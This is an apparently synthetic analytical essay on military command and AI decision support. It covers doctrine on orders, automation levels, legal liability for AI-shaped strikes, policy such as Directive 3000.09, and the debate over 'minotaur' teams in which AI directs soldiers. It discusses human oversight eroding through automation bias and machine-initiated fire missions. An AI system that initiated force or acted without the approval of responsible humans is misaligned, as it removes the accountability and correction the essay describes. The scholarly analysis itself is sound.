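# Whether Military Commanders Should Take Orders from AI Systems, and How People and AI Are Meant to Work Together in Headquarters

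## Orders, command and staff work in a headquarters

A commander directs a force through a headquarters, whose staff collect reports, work out what is happening, plan what the force should do next and send out orders. Over the past decade armed forces have brought artificial intelligence (AI) into this work. Some systems combine reports from many sensors and sources into one account of the situation, a task known as intelligence fusion. Others propose targets, suggest plans or draft text. Most are decision-support systems, which offer assessments or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. As these systems do more of the work, and do it faster, it becomes harder to tell how much the person at the end of the process is still deciding. This raises the question of whether an officer or soldier could, or should, ever take an order from an AI system.

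### Commanders and their staffs

An order is a direction from someone with legal authority over the recipient, who must obey it if it is lawful. In a headquarters, that authority belongs to the commander. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* explains that American joint doctrine, the guidance common to all the services, defines command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) adds that this authority comes with rank or assignment and that the law enforces it, which distinguishes a commander from a manager. The same manual holds that "command is personal", meaning that an individual commands, not an organisation or a headquarters. This contrasts individuals with organisations rather than machines, so it does not settle anything about AI, but it does show how narrowly the Army defines who can command.

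Commanders have both authority and responsibility, but they can delegate only the authority. They may let a deputy, a subordinate commander or a staff member decide certain matters on their behalf. Under U.S. Army doctrine, the delegate answers to the commander for how he or she used the authority, and the commander remains responsible for everything the delegate did. This arrangement assumes that the delegate can be held to account, and it is hard to see how a program could be.

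The staff are the officers who gather information, plan and draft orders for the commander, and they have no command authority of their own. American staffs divide the work into numbered sections. ARSOF History's *General Staff System* lists 1 as personnel, 2 as intelligence, 3 as operations and training, 4 as logistics and 6 as signals, with a chief of staff supervising them all. Even if the intelligence officer is the only person in the headquarters who understands why a bridge matters to the enemy, he or she can only recommend a strike on it. The commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the decision, must order it.

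Command and control are different things, although soldiers usually say the words together. Control, in the Army's usage, is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. It includes collecting, processing and passing on information, and the Army calls it more science than art because so much of it rests on things a staff can measure. A commander who decides that a brigade will cross a river at dawn is exercising command. Tracking which battalions have reached the bank, calculating how long their fuel will last and telling the artillery when to shift its fire are control. Most military AI has been used for control, where there is plenty of data and a wrong calculation is easier to spot than a wrong judgment. The two overlap, however. Air University describes control as the commander's direction to his forces, a form of communication that conveys decisions.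 A routine control message generated by software may therefore look exactly like an order to the battalion receiving it.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, US joint doctrine has counted as official advice since 2019, and the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations". If doctrine is only advice to a commander, a ranked list from an AI system can hardly have more authority. Guidance on AI in particular is recent. The US Air Force issued Doctrine Note 25-1 on the role of AI in air operations in 2025, and CDO Magazine's *US Air Force Outlines AI Role in Air Operations in New Doctrine* (2025) reports that the note identifies gaps in the existing guidance.

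### How a plan becomes an order

US Army headquarters plan by a fixed routine, the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial guide to the doctrine, describes it as an iterative method for understanding a situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is one possible plan that a staff puts to its commander. The process has seven steps:

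1. **Receipt of mission.** A higher headquarters sends a task. The staff gathers maps and estimates and works out how much time it has.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff establishes what the task requires, what the enemy is doing and what the ground allows.
3. **Course of action development.** Planners sketch several ways of doing the job.
4. **Course of action analysis.** The staff plays each plan through against the enemy's likely reactions, which soldiers call wargaming.
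5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff weighs the plans against agreed criteria and usually recommends one.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander picks a plan, alters it or sends the staff back to work.
7. **Orders production, dissemination and transition.** The staff writes up the chosen plan, issues it on the commander's authority and hands it to the people who will run the operation.

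AI is best established at the second step. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) give the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software detects, tags and traces objects or people in imagery and other intelligence, so that analysts can decide where to look first. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that mistakes early in the process grow more serious as planning goes on. For example, if software mislabels a vehicle in step two, staff can take it as evidence of an enemy battalion in step four and make it a target in step seven.

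The use of AI is newer and more experimental in the steps that generate and compare plans. Nurkin and Siegel describe war games at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting in which planners used large language models, programs that produce text from patterns in a vast body of earlier text, to lay out information about a region and an adversary. The planners then used that information to refine their own courses of action. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, go much further in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*. They imagine a suite of software that would develop, analyse and compare courses of action simultaneously and keep revising them as reports came in. An officer could correct a plan by talking to the software, sketching on a board or marking part of the plan as bad. Writing the order, the last step, is also an obvious candidate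 for AI, since an Army order follows a set format of five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal) that a language model can readily fill in.

McDowell and colleagues leave approval to the commander, but one of their fictional scenes shows how limited that approval might become. The enemy jams a major's communications earlier than expected. The software reports that the current plan no longer suits the mission and offers three alternatives, ranked by expected success. The major looks at two. One is cautious and would achieve only part of the mission. The other would achieve all of it with slightly fewer expected casualties, but depends on a distant battalion that may not know about the plan. Another officer gets word to that battalion, the expected success rate rises, and the major gives the order. The major formally makes the decision, but the options,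 casualty estimates and success rates all come from the same software, and the scene shows no other way for the major to check them.

McDowell and colleagues think that much of what looks slow in today's planning, such as repetition, group discussion and restating ideas in different forms, exists so that tired people under stress will understand and trust the plan. They warn that engineers who automate those parts away may save hours but leave people without that understanding. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process* handbook similarly says that the process works only if the commander is involved and the staff has mastered it.

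### Mission command

In mission command, the superior states the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The idea goes back to the Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, and above all to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff, who held that no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Officers on the spot would see things that headquarters could not. The Army's favourite American example is the letter Ulysses Grant sent to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told him to break up Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could reach, but left the method to him.

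Under the U.S. Army manual, subordinates have a duty to depart from their instructions when events have made them obsolete, provided they stay within the commander's intent, the short statement of purpose and desired result that heads the plan. An officer who carries out an attack exactly as ordered after it has become pointless has failed at the job. Anyone who received directions from a machine would therefore need to know what the directions were for as well as what they required.

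Writers disagree about how automation will affect mission command. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear it will suffer. They expect a growing temptation to interfere, since networks already let a distant general or politician watch a squad in real time. The commander would turn from a coach into a chess player moving pawns, and senior leaders might skip the advice of their own staffs. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an Army War College article, argues instead that AI could improve decisions at every level by condensing battlefield information, while leaving frontline commanders their freedom. Both outcomes seem possible with the same equipment. Much depends on whether captains as well as generals receive the combined information, and on whether generals can resist using it to run the captains'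 battles. Existing habits will also matter. A study of 52 student research projects, discussed in the War College's journal War Room, confirmed that the Army has struggled to practise mission command even in garrison, and the students partly blamed bureaucracy.

### Working alongside machines

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and machines, which adjust to each other as they work. Nurkin and Siegel break it into four elements: the humans, the machines, their interactions and the interfaces they interact through. People usually picture the "loyal wingman", a cheap uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a crewed jet while the pilot directs it. Nurkin and Siegel want the term to also cover software with no physical form, which is what headquarters staff mostly team with.

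Two phrases that recur throughout the debate describe how much control a person keeps. With a human *in the loop*, nothing happens until a person approves, as when a program proposes a strike and an officer must accept it before it goes ahead. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person stops it. A warship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode, for example, fires at incoming missiles without a person's approval, but the crew can halt it. The terms are used loosely. Simonetti and Tripodi, for instance, want a human "on the loop" for decisions, but the role they describe, in which people apply judgment and professional experience, sounds more like being in the loop.

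Either arrangement can fail because people misjudge the machine. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers often cite the American Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border in March 2003, killing both airmen, after the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The crew had very little time, and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment contributed, so bias is at most part of the explanation. The reverse error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term. In their experiments, watching a statistical model make forecasts, including mistakes, made people less willing to bet on it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen the model do better. Both errors can occur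 in the same headquarters if one officer accepts everything the software flags and another ignores it.

### Ten levels of automation

"In" and "on" the loop are coarse categories. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had drawn up a finer scale in 1978 while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. In slightly shortened form it runs as follows:

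| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job once the person has worked it out | All of the deciding |
| 2 | Helps by determining the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Helps determine the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
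| 6 | Selects an action and gives the person plenty of time to stop it | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know | Nothing, unless told |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone | Nothing, unless told |

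When an enemy artillery battery opens fire, a screen that shows only where the battery is gives the officer information. This barely counts on the scale, because the computer has not yet taken part in the decision. If the screen proposes hitting the battery with a particular rocket launcher, that is a recommendation, at level 3 or 4. At level 5 the computer sends the fire mission if the officer approves it, so a human is in the loop. At level 6 the computer sends the mission after, say, sixty seconds unless the officer cancels it, so the human is on the loop. The difference matters if the officer is called away to the telephone, because a level 6 system will fire without a reply and a level 5 system will not.

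Suppose the system sends the launcher's crew an instruction to fire, and they must comply. The scale has no row for this. Sheridan and Verplank were thinking about machines that act under human supervision, so from level 5 upwards the computer carries out the action. An instruction reverses the roles, because the machine selects the action and people perform it. The nearest row is level 4, but without the person's freedom to decline. If the message had the force of an order, silence would no longer count as a refusal or a consent, and a crew that did nothing would be disobeying.

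The scale is also limited because it gives one number to a system that may do several jobs at different levels. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed rating separately how far a machine gathers information, analyses it, selects a decision and carries it out. A headquarters program could score high on the first two and low on the rest. The single number also describes the system's design and leaves out the conditions in which people use it. An officer with ten seconds per approval and no second source of information is formally at level 5, but may have little more influence on the result than someone at level 7.

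### Three questions about authority

Discussions of "taking orders from AI" mix three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether a machine's output can legally be an order. That depends on who holds legal authority and who has a duty to obey, regardless of how good the output is. The second is whether people should ever be bound by such output. The quality of the machine's judgment matters here, as does who would answer for its mistakes, and a country could in principle change its law if the case were good enough. The third is whether people already treat the output as an order in practice, which we can learn only by observing exercises, experiments and wars.

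A machine's legal authority can easily differ from its influence in practice. A captain may be legally free to reject every target the software proposes, yet have rejected none after six months of long shifts. Another army might one day give a machine's instructions legal force and find that its sergeants ignore them.

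## Whether a machine's output can be an order in law

Under American and Australian military law, only a person can give an order. This follows from how legislators defined the offence of disobedience, long before headquarters had software that could propose a target. Neither country has a statute that states it as a rule about AI.

### Who can bind a soldier

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs discipline in the US armed forces, has three articles on disobedience. Article 90 covers wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer and allows the death penalty in time of war. Article 91 covers warrant officers and enlisted members who disobey a warrant officer, a noncommissioned officer or a petty officer. Article 92 covers disobedience of general orders and regulations, which only senior officials and commanders may issue. It also covers disobedience of any other lawful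 order from "a member of the armed forces" that the recipient has a duty to obey.

That last category is the widest, and it does not depend on rank. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the President's rules for applying the Code, gives the example of a sentry, so a private on guard can order a colonel to halt. But the order must still come from a member of the armed forces, which excludes a program and the civilian contractor who maintains it, however good their information is.

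The Manual also requires the person giving an order to have authority over the recipient's duties, which may come from law, regulation, custom or another order. The order must relate to military duty and require a specific act, so telling someone to do their duty is too vague to count. Courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one takes a risk, unless the order is plainly illegal. An order can take any understandable form and be sent by any means, including a shout, a flag or text on a screen. It can therefore reach a soldier through a machine, even though the machine cannot issue it.

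Australian law gives the same result. Section 27 of the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 makes it an offence to disobey a lawful command from a superior officer. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, a University of Queensland brief based on his 2023 article, quotes the High Court of Australia describing military service as a relation between two members, one with the right to give lawful orders and the other obliged to obey them. His example of an order outside that relation is an officer telling a subordinate to walk the officer's wife's poodle.

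### Refusing an order that software helped to shape

A harder case is an order that an officer gives after relying on software. The officer clearly has the authority to give it, but the facts behind it may be wrong, and the soldier carrying it out may attack something the law protects.

In Australia, according to Walker-Munro, soldiers may presume that an order is lawful if it comes from a superior acting within his or her professional competence and is not clearly illegal. They must still obey an order that is merely negligent, such as one that carries a high degree of risk. If an order is ambiguous, they must ask for clarification, and if they get none, they must act within the laws of armed conflict. They must disobey an order when they have good reason to believe it is unlawful. Lawyers call the clearest cases manifestly unlawful. The standard example is an order to shoot prisoners, which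 anyone can see is wrong without more information.

Walker-Munro thinks autonomous military systems, by which he means drones and similar machines with some form of AI, will leave the duty to disobey unlawful orders largely intact but change what soldiers must do to fulfil it. Soldiers already need to be aware that they might receive an unlawful order and be willing to ask about it, with allowance for their rank, experience and any emergency. When a machine has supplied the facts behind an order, they also need to ask about the machine. He wants them to learn how these systems reach their recommendations and to be able to check the output, for example against ground, aerial or satellite surveillance, before anyone issues an order.

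He also holds that decisions should "never be made solely" by such a system. He makes this point while discussing operations without force, such as a flood rescue in which a bad recommendation could leave civilians to drown, so he does not limit it to killing. He is recommending how armed forces should work and does not claim that a statute already requires it.

His argument works better for commanders and staff, who can see the evidence, than for the people who fire the weapons. A rocket crew typically receives coordinates, a type of ammunition and a time. If the software has mistaken a clinic for a headquarters, the order looks like a lawful one, so its illegality is not manifest and the crew has no particular reason to question it. Walker-Munro compares trust in these systems to an airline passenger's trust in an autopilot, but passengers can rely on a long public record of safe flights,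 while a headquarters may never learn what was inside a building it destroyed. He also warns that past reliability does not guarantee future performance.

There may also be too little time to check. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike on a target recommended by an ally's model. The model's stated confidence is 0.94. An allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours building the case, but the commander has met none of its members. The commander's legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer, beginning with whether the available evidence identifies a lawful target independently of the AI. These questions are a shorter version of the checking that Walker-Munro wants. In ninety seconds a commander can find out whether a second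 source exists, but probably cannot obtain one.

### "The system told me to"

A soldier on trial for an unlawful strike might claim to have been obeying an AI system. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, excuses people who commit crimes under orders only if they were legally obliged to obey the government or superior, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

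The claim fails at the first condition, because a program is neither a government nor a superior and nobody has a legal obligation to obey it. The soldier would have to show that the message carried a person's order. Australia's defence, which Walker-Munro quotes from the Discipline Act, also requires an order but has a different test of knowledge. It protects someone who did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that the order they obeyed was unlawful. The United States has not joined the court, but its Rules for Courts-Martial contain a similar defence that also requires an order.

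The soldier would do better to plead a mistake of fact. Someone who fired because the system had labelled a clinic as a command post can say that he or she believed the label. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. The system's output is evidence of what the soldier believed, and the court can ask whether that belief was honest. A soldier who carelessly trusted the system may therefore not be guilty of a war crime, although a national court-martial could still convict him or her of neglecting a duty.

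Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A commander who orders a crime is liable more directly, under Article 25. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, place related duties on commanders. The Cove treats those two articles as the legal basis for the duties of Australian commanders who act on recommendations from AI systems they did not build and cannot fully audit.

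Software can be neither the commander nor the subordinate under Article 28. The court tries only human beings, so a program cannot be the responsible commander. A program also cannot form criminal intent, so its error is not a crime for which a human commander could be responsible. If the software wrongly selects a clinic and an operator approves the strike in good faith, there may be no underlying crime. Article 28 becomes relevant when people misuse the system. Suppose operators knowingly approve strikes on civilians because they can blame the software's label, and the commander keeps receiving casualty reports. A prosecutor could then argue fairly easily that the commander should have known about the crimes.

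### One building, four routes

A hypothetical brigade is fighting near a town. Its fusion system combines drone video, radio intercepts and phone locations, and identifies a three-storey building as an enemy command post. A rocket battery is within range. The building is a clinic whose staff use handheld radios, but nobody in the brigade knows this. The table compares four ways the identification might lead to a strike. A fire mission is the message that tells an artillery crew what to hit and with what.

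| Route | Is there an order, and whose is it? | If nobody objects | Who answers for the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst reports the building to the commander | No | Nothing happens until someone orders a strike | The analyst, if the analysis was careless |
| The commander signs a strike order | Yes, the commander's | The battery fires | The commander, for the decision to attack |
| The system sends the battery a fire mission under rules the commander approved beforehand | Yes, the commander's, if the mission is within those rules | The battery fires | The commander, for the rules and for trusting the system to apply them |
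| The system sends a fire mission without any such approval | No | The battery should not fire, but might | Each person for his or her own fault, and the state |

If a commander signed the order, a court would judge that decision on the information reasonably available at the time. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who asked for a second source and found that it agreed would be in a much better position than one who signed after a glance. In *From Strategy to Orders*, Vestner (2023) doubts that armed forces will let AI systems formally instruct their members. But he warns that if staff act on recommendations they cannot question or understand, the system may issue orders "de facto". The law would still attribute those orders to the officer who signed them, however little thought the officer gave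 them.

A configuration error that connects the targeting software to the battery's message network could produce the unapproved fire mission. The crew would have no duty to comply, so ignoring the message would not be disobedience. If they fired, they could not rely on the defence of superior orders, but they could plead an honest mistake if the message looked like every other fire mission. Vestner foresees that soldiers who receive instructions through information technology may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine created them, and he wants doctrine and directives to make the process transparent. The commander might answer for neglect if he or she knew about the open connection and left it alone, and the engineers might answer for their own work. It is quite possible that no individual committed a crime, but the state would still be responsible under international law for an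 unlawful attack by its armed forces.

### Whether the machine only passes the order on

The pre-approved fire mission is the difficult case, because a machine's message leads to an attack that no person has specifically chosen. On one view, the machine merely transmits the commander's order. Suppose the commander signed rules the day before requiring the battery to fire on missions from the system until 18:00 if the target is an enemy command post, lies inside a marked area, appears in two independent sources and is not on the list of protected sites.

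This view has good support. Under American law, it does not matter how an order is transmitted. Rules of engagement, which set out when and how military units may use force, can be issued as standing directives or execution orders. Vestner suggests that they could be programmed into an AI system as geographical zones, permitted tasks, time limits and advance permission to engage particular targets. Armies have long had similar arrangements. If a commander orders gunners to man their weapons whenever a siren sounds, their duty to respond to the siren comes from the commander's order.

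Unlike a siren, the system has to work out what the building is. The commander in the example has never heard of the clinic, and the battery would not fire unless the system concluded that the radio traffic indicates a headquarters and that its two sources are independent. Vestner also quotes a definition of a command as the will of the commander "expressed to bring about a particular action". That fits a signed order to strike a named building better than permission to strike whatever a program later classifies as a command post.

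The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the duty to fire from the choice of target. The duty comes from the commander's standing order to the battery, and the system's output triggers it. American law already treats standing orders somewhat differently from personal commands. Article 90 requires an order directed specifically at the subordinate, so a prosecutor would probably use Article 92 to charge a crew that refused the mission. The choice of target comes partly from the software, so the software does more than relay the commander's order, but all of its authority comes from the commander.

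The system is not the commander's delegate either, because it is not a member of the armed forces and no court-martial can try it. A message outside the approved rules is therefore not an order. If the system sends the mission at 18:05, or counts the same intercept twice, the crew has no duty to fire. The crew can see the time but probably cannot see where the intercepts came from. The legal limit therefore protects them only if the message includes the evidence that the rules require.

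Changes on the battlefield also weaken the link between what a system does and what the commander decided. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation, which scatters in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the individual tanks and, if doing so breaks the law, how responsibility would attach to the commander who approved the original target. A software update can also weaken the link, because if engineers retrain the fusion model overnight, the commander has approved rules for a system that has since changed. The Cove proposes that such changes trigger a new legal review of decision-support software.

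The commander must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander can reasonably make that judgment in advance for a small area of empty desert over one hour. It is much harder for a town over a month, because people move and the value of each target changes. The broader the rules, the less convincing it is to say that the commander decided on a particular attack, even though the commander still answers for having approved the rules.

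### What current policy requires

The main American policy on autonomy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

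Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every strike. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the policy. The earlier directive required autonomous weapons to undergo senior review or qualify for an exemption, and it exempted cyber weapons.

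The directive therefore does not plainly cover planning and analysis software unless the software is part of a weapon system. This has an odd result in the clinic example. If the fusion system sent its fire mission straight to an uncrewed launcher, which then fired, the two together would look very much like an autonomous weapon. If it sends the same mission to a human crew who must comply, it is less clear that the directive applies, because people launch the rockets. Lawyers could argue that the software, the network and the battery together make up one weapon system. Just Security finds it similarly unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that plan, test and carry out several steps.

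In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that the military would adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline passed in September at the latest, apparently without a published revision. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which does not obviously include a computer program, but this definition applies only to the memorandum. The memorandum also says that commanders remain responsible and accountable, but that statement concerns civil liberties and privacy and is not a general rule about responsibility for AI-assisted strikes.

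The Pentagon has meanwhile changed its targeting guidance, which does cover the work before a weapon fires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a joint targeting publication that the Pentagon revised in April and did not release publicly. The publication anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. The pre-approved fire mission would fit that description. Under the publication, commanders also remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, whatever automated tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that describes present practice, which the publication does not commit the Pentagon to keeping.

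Broader American principles do cover decision tools, but they have less force. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The office surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, including tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. The review's director also said that the tenets were in a memo, not a department instruction.

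The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers military AI in general, including planning and analysis software as well as weapons. States that endorse it accept that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command and control, and that they should train users to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The Declaration comes closer than Directive 3000.09 to saying that people must remain in command, but it is not legally binding, so a soldier could not cite it as a separate legal ground for refusing an order.

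Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), also applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, including software used for analysis and planning. As an internal directive, it imposes duties on the ministry's people that the Political Declaration does not. They must establish human responsibility for AI systems and decide how people will control them. The Cove summarises the standard as "appropriate human oversight", and what is appropriate again depends largely on the system and the person using it.

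Australia's defence AI policy, adopted in March 2026, requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. According to The Cove, the policy does not yet define the standard for a commander who has seconds to act on an AI-derived target. Australian commanders working with allies therefore tend to follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. But Australian law still governs any strike order that an Australian commander signs.

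## The argument that AI should direct human soldiers

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that armed forces will drift towards having soldiers obey machines, even if no country changes its military law to require it, and that this may often be the right thing to do. Both are philosophers who work on the ethics of technology, and they were responding to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the working group that drafted the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

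Scharre compares a team in which people direct machines to a centaur, which is half human and half horse. His main example is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A radar and a computer can aim and fire it without help, but doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, which reduces the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre thinks such a team will usually do better than a person or a machine working alone, because the machine is fast and precise and the person can cope with surprises and moral questions.

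Sparrow and Henschke call a team in which an AI system directs people a "minotaur", after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a man's body. They expect minotaurs to replace centaurs, teams in which people direct the AI, in much of land and naval warfare.

### The case for putting machines in charge

The argument begins with a gap between what AI and robots can do. Early AI researchers expected machines to struggle most with things people find hard, such as chess and mathematics. Seeing, walking and picking things up turned out to be harder, because people do them without thinking and cannot easily write down how. Sparrow and Henschke conclude that AI is better at mental tasks than robots are at physical ones, and will remain so for the foreseeable future. An army can already use software to find, track and rank targets, but it still needs several people to tow a gun through mud,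 set it up and load it, and a warship still needs people to service its engines. They think drones have hidden this gap because an aircraft has little to bump into and nothing to pick up.

If machines are better at directing soldiers than at physical tasks such as carrying, armed forces will find it easier to replace the people who give orders than the people who follow them. Scharre and others doubt that software can judge which targets are lawful. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes this judgment easy, because in some battles every enemy tank or submarine is a legitimate target.

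They take their next premise from Thomas Adams, who argued in 2001 that faster combat would leave people too little time to decide and push armed forces to hand decisions to computers. A force that waited for human decisions would lose to one that did not, so each side would have a reason to adopt minotaurs first.

The last premise is moral. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to needless risk, and above all not to let them kill one another by mistake. If AI direction prevents friendly fire and finds the enemy sooner, a commander who insists on human direction is sacrificing soldiers' lives for a principle. A country fighting for a just cause also has a moral reason to field the strongest force it can.

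The first premise was plausible in 2023, though it depends on a gap between AI and robotics that could close. The paper lacks the evidence its moral premise needs. Sparrow and Henschke cite no trial in which AI direction reduced friendly fire, and a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003 after its own system misclassified the aircraft. The need for speed also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. It may justify letting a machine aim a gun at an incoming shell, but an infantry platoon deciding whether to cross a valley usually has minutes or hours.

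### Warehouses and lorries

Sparrow and Henschke point out that minotaurs already exist in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms determine which goods to ship and how, and workers follow instructions on handheld devices for what to collect and where to find it. The software assigns each item to whatever location will save collection time, so goods have no fixed place and workers could not find them without the software. Elsewhere in the warehouse, robots bring shelves to a table where a person takes out the goods and packs them.

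Long-haul trucking has changed in the same way. Logistics software assigns drivers their loads and routes, and sensors report their speed and driving to the company. Some drivers receive automatic penalties. Sparrow and Henschke say these arrangements spread mainly because they were easier to build than self-driving lorries, and also because they reduce road deaths.

These cases show that people will work under a machine's direction every day, but they are weaker evidence about war. Amazon's software has accurate records of where the goods are because it assigned their locations, and nobody is moving the shelves to make those records wrong. The workers also depend on the system, and if it fails they stand idle until it comes back. That is an inconvenience for Amazon, but an infantry company left waiting because the enemy had jammed its communications could be destroyed.

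### Advice with "the moral force of orders"

Sparrow and Henschke describe how AI could gradually come to direct soldiers without anyone announcing that it was in command. Their example is the US Army's plan for a mixed-reality headset that would show soldiers tactical information. The Army asked industry for software that could detect targets, predict tactics and act as a "battlefield assistant". Even if the software only gave advice, soldiers would have strong reasons to follow it, because it would draw on drones and sensors they cannot see and would often be right. Soldiers who overruled it would risk their comrades' lives as well as their own. The two philosophers expect that soldiers in small units would eventually spend most of their time pursuing goals that an AI had set.

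Sparrow made this point more briefly in *AI* (2023), a US Army War College podcast with Scharre. He expected AI systems to give human teams orders, or perhaps advice with "the moral force of orders". Suppose a headset marks a doorway as dangerous and recommends another route. The sergeant has no legal duty to follow it. But if she ignores the warning and one of her soldiers dies in the doorway, she will have to explain herself to the soldier's family and probably to an inquiry. If she follows the advice and it turns out badly, hardly anyone will ask why she followed it. After a few such cases, the sergeants in that battalion will do what the headset recommends.

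Sparrow therefore wants people to pay more attention to how a team behaves than to its formal hierarchy. By that test, he and Henschke suspect that Scharre's own example, the gun that needs an operator's approval, is really a minotaur, because the operator is very unlikely to refuse.

This part of the argument confuses two reasons soldiers might follow a machine. The first is that its advice is better than their own judgment, in which case ignoring it may wrong the people it would have protected. The second is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. This bias can explain why soldiers would obey, but it doesn't give them a duty to, and if anything it is a reason to train them to refuse more often. The advice has moral force only if someone has shown that it is better than the soldier's own judgment in that kind of situation, and a soldier about to go through a doorway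 cannot tell which kind of situation it is.

### Scharre's reply

Scharre called the paper "really compelling" in the podcast and conceded much of it. He agreed that machines are better at office work than at emptying a wastepaper basket. He also conceded that the example behind his own metaphor no longer holds. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people and programs played as teams, and for a time those teams were the best players in the world. According to Scharre, chess programs are now so strong that the human adds nothing and "just gets in the way". Kasparov has since suggested that people should act as shepherds, choosing which program to use for which job.

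Scharre thinks there may be tasks that people should do even if a machine could do them better, and he regards decisions about the use of force as the core of the military profession. Where only accuracy and reliability matter, as in driving, he would let the better performer do the job. He also rejects the idea that technology itself determines how people use it. China and the United States have the same facial recognition software available but use it very differently, because their governments and societies made different choices.

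Sparrow agrees that these moral concerns should be central, but he doubts that an army at war will be able to give them much weight. If an enemy hands command to AI and starts winning, it will be hard to refuse to do the same on the ground that following machines is dehumanising. Scharre accepts that the pressure is real, since a country that neglects its defence could cease to exist. The two disagree less than their metaphors suggest, because Scharre is describing a team that armed forces should try to build, while Sparrow is predicting the one he thinks they will get.

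The same force might be both a minotaur and a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke admit that this depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad that takes its goals from an AI is a minotaur, but if a human captain commands the AI, the company as a whole may be a centaur. Sparrow compares this to Uber, whose drivers go where an algorithm sends them while people run the business. Human control at the top changes little for the squad, since a general may be fully in charge of a system that tells ten thousand people where to go.

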